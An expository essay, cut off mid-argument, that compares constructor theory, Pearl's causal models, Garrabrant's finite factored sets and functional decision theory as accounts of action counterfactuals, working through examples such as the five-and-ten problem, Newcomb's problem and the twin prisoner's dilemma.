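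So an agent can sometimes know what it will do before it does it. Taylor's conclusion that it can't contradict its own computer still holds, but for a different reason. If an agent would defy any proof about its action, as in "playing chicken with the universe", a sound formal system contains no such proof. An agent that would not defy the proof may find one, and the five-and-ten problem shows how badly it can then choose. Taylor's argument removes an apparent contradiction between choice and determinism, but it does not prevent an agent from choosing badly because of what it knows about itself.

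One can also object that the account assumes what it should explain, since it takes the agent's freedom to act as basic. Taylor accepts that this is an assumption but argues that a theory of decisions has little point without it, because there would be no sense in which an agent "can" choose one option over another. Taylor aims to show that the assumption is consistent with physical causality, even when the agent applies that causality to itself. Taylor has since called the account underspecified or problematic in places, and has built a more specific model using linear logic.

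After someone pointed out the resemblance between Taylor's account and constructor theory, Taylor wrote that constructor theory was the best-known way of reconciling physical causality with choice. Both accounts follow Popper in holding that the content of a law is what it forbids. Deutsch holds that every experimental test checks a prediction that some transformation is impossible. Taylor likewise argues that one cannot say what it is to test a law without saying what somebody is able to do. Neither Deutsch nor Taylor starts from a complete history of the world and then asks whether alternatives to it are possible.

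Deutsch and Taylor disagree about what is basic. Deutsch leaves agents out of the laws, while Taylor holds that physics has no meaning apart from some agent's observations and actions. For Taylor, what is possible therefore depends on the agent. An agent cannot test a match that nobody can reach, whereas Deutsch ignores such local obstacles. Taylor's account also keeps the words "I" and "now", which the specification of a task leaves out. It can therefore express Emmy's thought that she could take that bill now, but only because it assumes from the outset that she can act.

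Deutsch and Marletto also differ from Taylor on determinism, since they require every device to be deterministic. Taylor rejects the picture of a finished history seen from no particular perspective, and holds that from the agent's own perspective the future is not yet determined. Taylor has also noted that agents in a deterministic world face a difficulty, because they never see what a second action would have done in the same situation. They can only try it in another situation and assume that the two situations are alike. Constructor theory builds that assumption into its determinism requirement. If Emmy sees someone take a $10 bill from another table, she can infer what a similar device would do to the bill in front of her.

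## Causal graphs and interventions compared with tasks

Emmy can learn by watching what other people do, but watching can mislead her. Storms are common when a barometer's needle is low because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not cause a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to separate causes from mere correlations.

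Suppose that the pressure is low on 30% of days and the needle is low on exactly those days. Storms occur on 80% of low-pressure days and on 5% of the others. Someone who sees a low needle should expect a storm with probability 0.8. Someone who pushes the needle down without regard to the weather should expect one with probability

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275,

the same as on any day picked at random. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability after seeing as P(storm | needle = low), and the probability after doing as P(storm | do(needle = low)). Ismael, in *Causation in a Physical World*, gives another case: bad breath is correlated with cancer, but treating bad breath is no way to prevent cancer.

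Pearl's causal models represent the difference with equations that have a direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill this way:

- Gas level := Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame := Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked := Flame × Meat on

The knob, gas and flame range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other variables are 0 or 1. In each equation, the variable on the left depends on those on the right, but not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each variable on the right to the one on the left gives the causal graph. If the arrows form no loop, fixing the variables that have no equation determines all the rest. For example, if the gas is connected, the knob is on high, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill, the meat ends up well done.

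An intervention sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. To set the flame to low, we delete the equation for Flame, write Flame := 1 and leave the other equations alone. (In practice, we might pour in kerosene and light it with a match.) The gas level stays at 3 and the meat comes out rare, because the change spreads only in the direction of the arrows.

### Three steps to a counterfactual

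A question about a particular past case also has to use what we know about that case. Pearl's recipe for such questions has three steps, and his example of a firing squad shows how they work. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, gives the equations. Let U be 1 if the court orders an execution, C if the captain signals, X and Y if the two executioners fire, and D if the prisoner dies:

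C := U, X := C, Y := C, D := max(X, Y).

We learn that the prisoner died, and we ask whether he would have lived if executioner X had not fired.

1. *Infer the background.* Since he died, somebody fired. So the captain signalled and the court gave the order, which means U = 1.
2. *Intervene.* Replace X := C with X := 0.
3. *Predict.* U is still 1, so the captain signals, Y fires and the prisoner dies anyway.

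If we had treated "X did not fire" as evidence, we would have concluded that the captain never signalled and the prisoner lived. We can also use the recipe to answer Goodman's question about which facts to keep when we imagine a match being struck. We keep the background and every equation except the one we replaced, then recompute the rest.

Cutting a variable off from its causes can make a conditional true even when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false. Executioner X did in fact fire, so the sentence "if X had fired, then if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died" has a true antecedent. Setting X to 1 cuts X off from the captain, even though 1 is its actual value. Removing the signal then stops only Y, so X still fires, the prisoner dies and the sentence is true. But its consequent, that the prisoner would have died if the captain had not signalled, is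 false because neither executioner would then have fired.

Stern credits the philosopher Rachel Briggs with showing in 2012 that conditionals of this kind violate modus ponens, which holds in the accounts of Stalnaker and Lewis. To fix this, Stern proposes a revised account of closeness between worlds. The violation matters for agents because a forecast made by intervening on an action can be wrong even for the action the agent takes. This happens when the action's causes also affect something besides the action.

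### One circuit with two possible sources

A causal model contains information that a list of possible tasks does not, as a simple circuit shows. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* (johnswentworth, 2019) considers a resistor that an engineer could connect to either a voltage source, which keeps the voltage V constant, or a current source, which keeps the current I constant. Suppose that in both circuits the resistance R is 5 ohms, the voltage is 10 volts and the current is 2 amperes, in accordance with Ohm's law, V = I × R. The engineer then swaps in a 10-ohm resistor.

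| | Voltage source | Current source |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | V := 10, I := V / R | I := 2, V := I × R |
| With R = 5 | 10 V, 2 A | 10 V, 2 A |
| After do(R = 10) | 10 V, 1 A | 20 V, 2 A |

In constructor theory, these two changes are tasks on the resistor together with its voltage and current:

(10 V, 5 Ω, 2 A) → (10 V, 10 Ω, 1 A)

(10 V, 5 Ω, 2 A) → (20 V, 10 Ω, 2 A)

Both outcomes are possible, given enough energy. (The resistor starts at 20 watts and ends at 10 in one case and 40 in the other, so a full specification would list different supplies.) Ending with 10 volts, 10 ohms and 2 amperes is impossible for an ordinary resistor because it would violate Ohm's law. The possibility statements rule out that outcome but leave the other two open. The causal model shows which of the two would happen because it includes what the source holds fixed.

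A constructor theorist could include the source in the substrate. Once a 10-ohm resistor is connected to a voltage source, reaching 1 ampere by the time a timer finishes is a possible task for the isolated circuit, and remaining at 2 amperes is not. This applies the earlier rule for isolated substrates, which needs a starting state. An intervention supplies that state by replacing the resistor and keeping the source and wiring. None of the works cited here combines the two theories in this way, but they fit together well.

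The direction of the arrows depends on the level of description, though. Commenters on *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* pointed out that engineers usually build a current source from a voltage source and a feedback controller. An ideal source of either kind would also need unlimited energy, so each set of equations holds only over a limited range of resistances. In reply, johnswentworth compared the current source to a thermostat. It is correct to say that turning the dial causes the room to warm up, even though the temperature and the burner affect each other in a loop at a lower level. johnswentworth suspects that reversing an arrow always requires a controller that contains some model of the system. An agent is a controller of this kind, so we should expect the direction of the arrows around it to depend on the level of description too.

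Another commenter objected to the claim that, because we *can* swap the resistor, these counterfactuals are physical facts. Unless somebody does swap it, this seems to base one counterfactual on another, or on what is possible. johnswentworth conceded that counterfactuals ultimately belong to our map of the world, although the world constrains which maps are useful. Constructor theorists need not concede as much, because they hold that it is a fact about the world that some device could swap the resistor. But that fact does not include what the source would hold constant during the swap, so they still need the source's equations.

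### Which interventions are possible

Causal models assume that interventions make sense. Earlier philosophers tried to explain them through human action. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. This account is hard to apply to the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, since nobody can push continental plates together, and harder still to apply to the very early universe, where no agent could exist.

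An action can be freely chosen without being a proper intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experimenter who looks at the air pressure and freely chooses to set a barometer's needle to match. The needle still correlates with storms but does not cause them. In another case, a doctor gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because they expect to. An intervention on the drug has to be "surgical", meaning that it can change the patients' health only through the drug.

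The philosopher James Woodward defines interventions in these causal terms, without requiring a human to perform them. He counts an intervention as possible if it is logically or conceptually possible. That seems too broad, because contraceptive pills cause epilepsy in some logically possible worlds with different laws, and what happens in those worlds doesn't show what the pills do in ours.

Constructor theory has a notion of possibility that lies between what people can do and what logic allows. Moving a continental plate is presumably a possible task, even though nobody has the equipment. Changing the energy of a sealed tank and nothing else is an impossible one. One could therefore require that, for an intervention that sets a variable to x, the task

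{x₁ → x, x₂ → x, x₃ → x, …}

is possible while everything that affects the outcome by another route keeps its attributes. In the drug trial, the substrate would include the patients' expectations, and the task would leave them unchanged. This proposal goes beyond anything in Woodward or Deutsch. It would give causal modellers a physical reason for rejecting some interventions, and it would not tie causation to human abilities.

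The two theories also make similar assumptions about parts. In a causal model, one can replace one equation without changing the others, and constructor theory's principles of locality and composition let one treat substrates and tasks separately. But parts with separate states can share a mechanism. In an old car, for example, the generator and the water pump have separate states, but a single belt turns both, so a mechanic who cuts the belt to stop the generator also stops the pump. Causal modellers have to assume that they can change mechanisms one at a time, because this does not follow from locality.

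Constructor theory also does not explain causation in non-causal terms. Woodward gives up that aim, because he defines interventions as causal processes. The definition of a constructor is circular in the same way, unless one treats possibility as primitive.

### Where to cut when the agent is a mechanism

To evaluate the $10, Emmy would intervene on her own action. Soares and Fallenstein object that this requires a graph in which her action is a single node. Her actual action is a long physical process in which a program runs, a processor sends a signal, and an arm moves.

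Suppose a sensor reads the signal and pulls the $10 away whenever Emmy is about to reach for it. If she intervenes on the arm, the sensor still reads "take the $5", the $10 stays where it is, and the model predicts that she gets it. If she intervenes on the signal, the sensor reacts and she gets nothing. The signal is clearly the better place to intervene, since she cannot move her arm without sending it. But the same reasoning supports intervening even earlier, and the theory of interventions does not determine where to stop. Intervening on the program changes the behaviour of anybody who has read the program, and intervening on the programmer's intentions changes still more.

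Emmy cannot settle it by experiment either. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how an experimenter could in principle measure the effects of an action by finding many similar agents facing the same decision, assigning each an action at random, and recording the results. The experimenter has to be outside the system, so that nobody in it could have foreseen the assignments, but Emmy is inside the system she would need to study.

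Another difficulty is choosing the variables. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, notes that Pearl's method for inferring causes from statistics also needs a list of variables, which somebody has to supply. Good reasoning doesn't fix a bad list, and a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may still reason well from it. Philosophers are still working on what makes a list good; McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, asks what makes a causal model "apt". Including every variable wouldn't work, because many of them would be exact functions of one another, and Pearl's method works poorly with such variables.

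The same weakness appears when one computation occurs in several places. Garrabrant says in an interview with Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, that if X and X′ are copies with the same information, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable responds to. A causal graph requires an answer, because the arrow to the third variable has to start at X or X′. Filan adds the case of a Go player who chooses a move by predicting what will follow it. What will happen shapes the prediction, the prediction leads to the move, and the move leads to what happens. Arrows for these three steps would form a loop, which Pearl's graphs do not allow.

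### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant responds by starting from a finite set of possible worlds and deriving the variables from it. A variable is a partition, which groups the worlds by the answer to some question. A factorization is a set of such questions for which every combination of answers fits exactly one world. (Gallow's models similarly required every combination of values to be possible.) Garrabrant counts 1,681 factorizations of a set of 8 worlds, and more than 4 × 10²¹ for 24 worlds.

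His example is a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, which makes four worlds. Number and colour factorize these worlds. Following Goodman, one can also define an odder variable, which is "bleen" for a blue 0 or a green 1 and "grue" for a green 0 or a blue 1. Number and this variable also factorize the four worlds.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. If the factors are number and colour, the history of number is {number}, and the history of grue-or-bleen is {number, colour}. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's history, so number comes before grue-or-bleen. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories do not overlap. Garrabrant extends this definition to cases where some facts are already known, and proves that two variables are orthogonal given those facts exactly when they are statistically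 independent given those facts in every probability distribution that the factors can generate.

Statistics can therefore help choose the factors. Suppose the symbol is 0 with probability 0.9 and, independently, blue with probability 0.9. Then it is bleen with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If number and grue-or-bleen were independent, a bleen 0 would have probability 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738, but its actual probability is 0.81. This is evidence against treating number and grue-or-bleen as the factors.

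The theory also determines when a counterfactual is clear. Changing one factor while keeping all the others fixed gives exactly one world, so "if the symbol had been 1" is clear. "If the symbol had been grue" is unclear because one could change either the number or the colour. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if it contains all the information in its history. Often it is enough for a variable to be counterfactable *relative to* what the agent cares about, meaning that the different ways of changing the variable make no difference to those things.

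This definition also works well for the two bills, though Garrabrant does not apply it to them. Suppose one factor is what Emmy's program chooses and the other is whether a cosmic ray makes her arm do the opposite. She can take the $10 because her program chose it, or because her program chose the $5 and a ray struck. So "if she had taken the $10" is ambiguous. The ambiguity is harmless if she cares only about the money in her wallet, since she has $10 either way. But if an interviewer also pays her according to what her program chose, the ambiguity matters and the condition fails. The definition therefore separates the ordinary five-and-ten problem from the case of the security guard, which an ordinary causal graph does not do by itself.

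The theory may also remove the Go player's loop. A prediction is a coarser version of what happens, and a coarser variable never comes later than a finer one. The prediction can therefore come before the move, and the move before the full result. In the interview, Garrabrant adds that an agent's prediction of itself has to leave out detail because it must fit inside the computation it describes.

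These applications are early ideas, and Garrabrant expects some of them to be dead ends. The main results cover only finite sets. The theory also works poorly when four worlds are equally likely, because number, colour and grue-or-bleen are then pairwise independent and the statistics do not distinguish between them. Garrabrant expects such cases to be common among the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to mathematical statements, and he thinks the theory is "still far from ready" to infer causal relations between them. Like a causal graph, a factored set does not show whether any device could make the change that a counterfactual describes, but constructor theory could add that information.

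### Adding a node for the decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues keep causal graphs and add nodes to them. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent that represents its mechanism, the rule that sets its value. For a decision D, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule, written D̃.

In the security guard example, the applicant's rule D̃ determines whether it steals (D). The interviewer's forecast also depends on D̃, because the interviewer reads the applicant's source code. The applicant's payoff U depends on both D and the forecast. If the applicant has not yet learned the forecast, the main decision theories differ as follows.

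| Decision theory | What the agent calculates | What happens to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E[U given D = d] | It varies, because the action is evidence about the rule |
| Causal | E[U given do(D = d)] | It stays the same |
| Functional | E[U given do(D̃ = d̃)] | It varies, because it depends on the rule |

E is the expected value. Evidential and causal agents also take their observations as given. An applicant of either kind that already knows it has the job therefore learns nothing more about the forecast from its own action, and ignores the forecast. A functional decision theory agent does not take the observation as given, so it still considers the forecast.

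The graphs also show how to avoid a paradox. If somebody shows an agent a forecast of its action, the agent may do the opposite. A graph of this case contains a loop, with one arrow from the action to the forecast and another back to the action. MacDermott and colleagues recommend making forecasts depend on the decision rule instead, for example on what the agent would do if shown a certain forecast. This removes the loop, and the forecast can be accurate whatever the rule is.

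Copies remain a difficult case. Suppose two machines run programs compiled from the same source code. Intervening on the rule might mean altering the compiled program in one machine, which leaves the other unchanged, or changing how the code compiles everywhere, which changes both. MacDermott and colleagues call the first kind of model physical and the second, which functional decision theory uses, logical-causal. They concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover the effects of a logical intervention by observation and experiment. They suggest that an agent could often condition statistically on its decision rule instead of intervening on it.

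In constructor theory, reprogramming one machine and reprogramming both are possible tasks. Neither task is the same as the *original* code having a different output, which is not a transformation of any physical system.

### What capable agents have to learn

If learning to act well already requires a causal model, an agent may not need anyone to give it one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind by showing how to extract a world model from any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals, from its choices alone. By a world model they mean an estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, for every a, s and s′.

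1. Pick a state, an action and a result. Offer the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a left button, and then try the action n times and get the result at most k times. Or it can press a right button, and then try the action n times and get the result more than k times.
2. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier of the two.
3. Raise k from 0 to n. The agent starts on the right and at some point switches to the left. If it switches at about 70 out of 100, the probability is about 0.7.

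If the agent's success rate is never more than a fraction δ below the best achievable, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.07. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered a good model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception, since they can be optimal without any model.

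Results from 2026 weaken the conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot see the whole state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which task they face, so anything they know about the world must be in their memory. It also cites Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem that an agent that performs well under many interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

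These theorems are relevant to action counterfactuals because a world model covers actions the agent does not take. They also qualify the earlier conclusion that "can" does not yield "would". One agent's abilities across many carefully chosen goals, together with its choices between those goals, determine what would happen after each action, though a single possible task contains far less information.

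Nayebi also proves that even perfect knowledge of what happens after each action does not, in general, determine counterfactuals about a particular case. For example, a lamp might have two buttons, each of which lights it half the time, depending on a hidden coin flip. In one version, heads lights the lamp whichever button someone presses. In another, heads lights it for the left button and tails lights it for the right. No experiment with the buttons can distinguish the two versions. But if someone pressed left and the lamp lit, pressing right instead would also have lit it in the first version and would not have in the second. Emmy can still choose which button to press next, because she needs only the odds for each button to do that.

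A more serious limit is that the theorems concern agents like Alexei, which receive states and goals and return actions, in environments that respond only to those actions. To interpret the recovered model causally, Nayebi must assume that choosing an action amounts to intervening on it, which is false when an interviewer has read the agent's code. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from every state to every other, which excludes a safe that jams permanently and any action that destroys the agent. They note that their theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

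The result changes when the agent is not separate from its environment. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues treat their own actions as evidence about the world, so they end up following evidential decision theory. An embedded agent can therefore learn to predict well without learning the difference between seeing and doing.

### How causal models do on the five tests

In a causal model, the modeller has to supply the list of values that a decision can take. The modeller could just as easily give the rock with "Low" written on it a variable with the values "Low" and "High". Constructor theory handles options better, because a repertoire depends on what the hardware can do.

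Causal models meet the requirement of definite outcomes. Once someone has fixed the variables, the equations and the background conditions, a graph without loops gives each option one outcome or one probability distribution over outcomes.

*Self-knowledge.* In the five-and-ten problem, let the equations be A := 5 and U := A. Setting A to 10 deletes the equation A := 5, so U comes out as 10 whether or not Emmy has proved that equation. She doesn't need to explore at random or avoid looking at her own code. But she has to know that the second equation is U := A. If she always takes the $5, U := 5 fits everything that happens equally well. She can tell the two apart by reading the program for U or by seeing what it does with other inputs.

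When an agent has copies or faces a predictor, a causal model gives conflicting answers depending on where one intervenes. Mechanised graphs show the possible intervention points explicitly, but they don't determine which one the agent should use.

Causal models do best on the computation test. Solving the equations of a small graph takes very little computation, and the theorems about world models show that agents that successfully pursue long-term goals must already have learned much of what they need. This holds only where the rest of the world responds to what the agent does and not to how it decides.

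## Logical counterfactuals, copies and predictors

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard example of a world that responds to how an agent decides. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. Emmy may take two boxes, A and B, or only B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice, and put $1,000,000 in B if the forecast was that she would take only B, and otherwise left B empty.

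| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential agent treats each option as evidence about what is in B:

- Only B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

It therefore takes only B. Even a poor predictor is enough, since with these sums the evidential agent takes only B whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

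A causal agent reasons that its action cannot change what is already in the box. If p is the probability that B is full, the values are:

- Only B: $1,000,000 × p.
- Both boxes: $1,000,000 × p + $1,000.

Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the causal agent takes both. The predictor can follow the same reasoning, so it leaves B empty, and the agent usually gets $1,000.

The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy. Emmy and an exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Emmy's payoffs are the same as in the table for Newcomb's problem, with "the twin cooperates" in place of "B is full". David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.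 Causal agents defect and get $1,000 each, while evidential agents cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

The evidential rule has done better so far, but it does badly when the correlation comes from something that makes no predictions. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival $1,000,000. If exactly the people with the lesion smoke, an evidential agent values smoking at $11,000 and abstaining at $990,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. It therefore abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion.

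Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. To show that the problems differ, they ask which binding promises a causal agent would make. Before the prediction, it would promise to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill box B. But it would not promise to abstain from smoking, because this would not remove the lesion.

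### Choosing the output of a function

Their theory, functional decision theory, treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent asks which output of that function would lead to the best result, wherever something computes the function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of Emmy, so the function's output determines both what Emmy does and, with 99% reliability, what the predictor forecasts. Let F be the output of Emmy's decision function on the problem in front of her. She picks the action a that maximises

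E[U given do(F = a)],

where U is her payoff. Setting F to "only B" gives $990,000, and setting it to "both" gives $11,000. In the twin case, setting F to "cooperate" makes both twins cooperate. The lesion does not compute F, so its probability stays the same and she smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between F and the things that compute it subjunctive dependence. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, and the calculators may have different designers, but both displays depend on the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours have no such connection.

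An agent following the theory also keeps some promises after it has received the benefit. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver will rescue a dying agent from the desert only if she judges that the agent will pay her $1,000 on reaching the city. Causal and evidential agents would see no reason to pay once in the city, so a perceptive driver leaves them in the desert. A functional decision theorist pays because its decision function also shaped the driver's judgement, and observing that it has reached the city does not change that.

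### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Suppose Emmy's decision function outputs "only B". To evaluate taking both boxes, she has to suppose that the same function outputs "both" on the same input. This is a logical counterfactual, a statement of what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. But the function's output is as necessary as the sum of 6288 and 1048, so her supposition contradicts mathematics.

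Stalnaker and Lewis counted every conditional with an impossible antecedent as true. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates the problem this causes. Mathematicians accept "if there were a largest prime, then Q" whenever Q follows from the supposition, and in mathematics everything follows from a falsehood. By the same reasoning, if functional decision theory recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

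Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of their theory. They want an operation that takes any mathematical sentence and returns what an agent should believe supposing that sentence is true, but they do not know how to define one. Instead, they assume that somebody gives the agent a graph showing how each mathematical fact affects everything else. Nobody has shown how to learn such a graph from experience, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it is unclear whether Pearl's framework allows this.

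One response is to deny that the supposition has to be impossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, distinguishes two readings of "if my decision algorithm had a different output". Mars has two moons, and the number of its moons could have been odd, since it could have had three, but the number two could not have been odd. Similarly, "my decision algorithm" can mean whatever algorithm the agent uses, which could have been a different one. Kocurek thinks this reading is enough for functional decision theory's main recommendations. Only an agent that is certain which function it computes, and would stay certain under the supposition, needs the reading that makes the supposition impossible. Few people are in that position, but an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be.

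Yudkowsky and Soares consider something similar, an agent that asks what would happen if it used a different function, and object that this doesn't make the problem easier. The predictor modelled the agent's actual function, so the agent still has to imagine the forecast changing to match the replacement. The objection is fair if the replacement happens after the forecast. If it happens before, the predictor models a different agent, and the agent is making an ordinary supposition about the past. But Emmy then has to decide how far back to make the change, and she also has to suppose a change in a twin she has never met.

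Another approach is to let the agent prove what follows from each action. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, compare a graph-based version with one based on proof search. The proof-based version works well in the twin case. If Emmy (A) and her twin (T) run the same code on the same input, a formal system can prove that A = T. It can then prove "if A outputs cooperate, the payoff is $1,000,000" and "if A outputs defect, the payoff is $1,000". An agent that acts on these proofs cooperates, and no one has to draw a graph. But these are material conditionals, so the agent is vulnerable to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem and needs "playing chicken" or a carefully chosen search order to avoid them.

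A softer version of this approach assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. A logical inductor can give a sentence like "my function outputs both" a probability above zero until it has determined that the sentence is false. Until then, the agent can condition on the sentence in the usual way and calculate the expected payoff. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares noted that some functional decision theorists hoped for a rule of this kind, but that no formal definition of conditional probability covered false logical sentences. A logical inductor supplies these conditional probabilities but does not settle what they should be. As the agent gets better at predicting itself, the probability it gives to actions it will not take approaches zero, and it needs exploration to keep its estimates for those actions sensible. Both approaches get their counterfactuals from what the agent has not yet worked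 out, so they are least reliable for an agent that knows itself well.

### What philosophers object to

To account for impossible suppositions, some philosophers have extended Lewis's ranking of worlds to include impossible worlds. Others, including Jonathan Schaffer and Alastair Wilson, have extended causal models with nodes that could not have had other values. Kocurek prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a shift in what the agent's words mean. To suppose that a contradiction is true, the agent considers an interpretation of "not" on which the contradiction comes out true.

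Schwarz objects that an agent that supposes a false output presumably still believes elementary arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. The agent's beliefs then break the rule that a statement is at least as probable as anything that entails it. Kocurek replies that the theorist can apply the rules of probability to one set of logical words while the agent reasons with another. This keeps the probabilities coherent but doesn't determine which reinterpretation of the logical words is reasonable, and Kocurek admits that this depends on context.

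Schwarz also worries about how much changes with the supposition. Assume that the theory recommends one act in problem P and another in a different problem, P′. If Emmy supposes a different recommendation for P, may she hold the recommendation for P′ fixed? If she may not, she might choose an act in P because of the advantages of choosing some other act in P′.

Other objections concern the recommendations themselves. In Schwarz's blackmail case, someone can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because a person known to refuse would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the blackmail has already happened, so the person can no longer avoid it.

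*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes a similar case, in which the last person in the universe can see a live bomb in the left of two boxes. The right box is safe but costs a fee. A predictor with a failure rate of one in a trillion trillion put the bomb there after predicting that the person would choose the right box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because an agent whose function outputs "left" almost never sees a bomb and almost never pays the fee. That is a sensible reason for an engineer to build such an agent, but it may not persuade the person who can already see the bomb.

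One response to cases like this is that a decision theory should identify wise choices, not desirable dispositions or ways to program an AI. *Functional decision theory: not even wrong, also wrong* includes both this objection and the reply that the objection succeeds by definition. The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. Other agents respond to an embedded agent's program, so the question of how to design that program matters to the agent. But this does not show that the same answer is right for someone who has already seen the contents of the boxes.

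Schwarz's procreation case is harder to dismiss as a matter of definition. Emmy knows that having children would make her miserable. She also thinks her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. The theory therefore tells her to have children, and she does. An agent who follows causal decision theory in her position does not have children and has a better life.

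This makes it hard to judge a theory by how well its followers do. Schwarz points out that the result depends on whether we compare agents when they face the same choice or over lifetimes in which they face different ones. He would rather build a causal agent that cares about its twin, or has enough pride to defy a blackmailer. Someone could also punish agents for following functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a problem is unfair because it punishes agents for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes they will take.

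Two papers from 2026 try to make the comparison more exact. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) measures a theory's performance by imagining an intervention that makes a whole population follow it, for instance through education. Under certain assumptions, the best rule by this measure is for each agent to maximise its own counterfactual payoff under a subjective model. Sjölander calls this personal decision theory.

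*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) builds up to a realistic version of Newcomb's problem in stages: a lesion that affects people's desires, a lesion that affects the rule by which they decide, a prediction that is the same for every participant, and finally the standard problem. It asks anyone who rejects the causal answer in Newcomb's problem to identify the stage where they begin to disagree. Functional decision theory seems to recommend smoking even when the lesion affects the decision rule. The paper concludes that the taunt against causal agents, "Why ain'cha rich?", would count equally against functional decision theory in the paper's version of Newcomb's problem. So functional decision theory recommends one box only if the money depends on what the agent's function outputs, and a correlation between the decision rule and the money is not enough. Emmy may be unable to tell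 whether the money depends on that output.

### What constructor theory implies about copies

Constructor theorists have not written about Newcomb's problem or the twins in the works cited here, but their definitions apply to both. Let s be the complete state of a twin about to choose, and let c and d be the attributes of having cooperated and having defected. Exact twins have the same constitution, so by the determinism requirement they cannot end differently if both start in s and receive the same treatment. With only timers running beside them,

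(s, s) → (c, d) is impossible, and so is (s, s) → (d, c).

The distance between the rooms is irrelevant because a task specifies only intrinsic attributes. No signal passes between the twins, and the argument doesn't depend on their history. The argument captures the correlation that a causal agent ignores when it imagines defecting against a twin who cooperates.

The result comes from the determinism requirement, not from the definition of a task, which allows {s → c, s → d}.

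Calculators of different designs do not have the same constitution, so they require another argument, based on the task they share. If a task pairs each input with exactly one output, as {i → f(i)} does for a function f, then any two devices that perform it accurately agree on every input. The same argument applies to the predictor's model of Emmy, except in the 1% of cases in which the model is wrong.

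Constructor theory also gives some reason to think that such a predictor could exist. Deutsch conjectures that a computer able to simulate any physical system is physically possible. If Emmy's program is classical information, a device can copy it, and a computer can run the copy. The argument fails for an agent that bases its choice on a quantum measurement, because no device can reliably predict the result.

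None of this determines what would follow if the shared output were different. Suppose that s leads to defection. Then with only timers running, (s, s) → (d, d) is possible and (s, s) → (c, c) is impossible. To get cooperation, something has to change the starting state. Let s′ be the state of a twin with a program that cooperates. Reprogramming both twins is a possible task, and so is reprogramming only Emmy:

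(s, s) → (s′, s′)

(s, s) → (s′, s)

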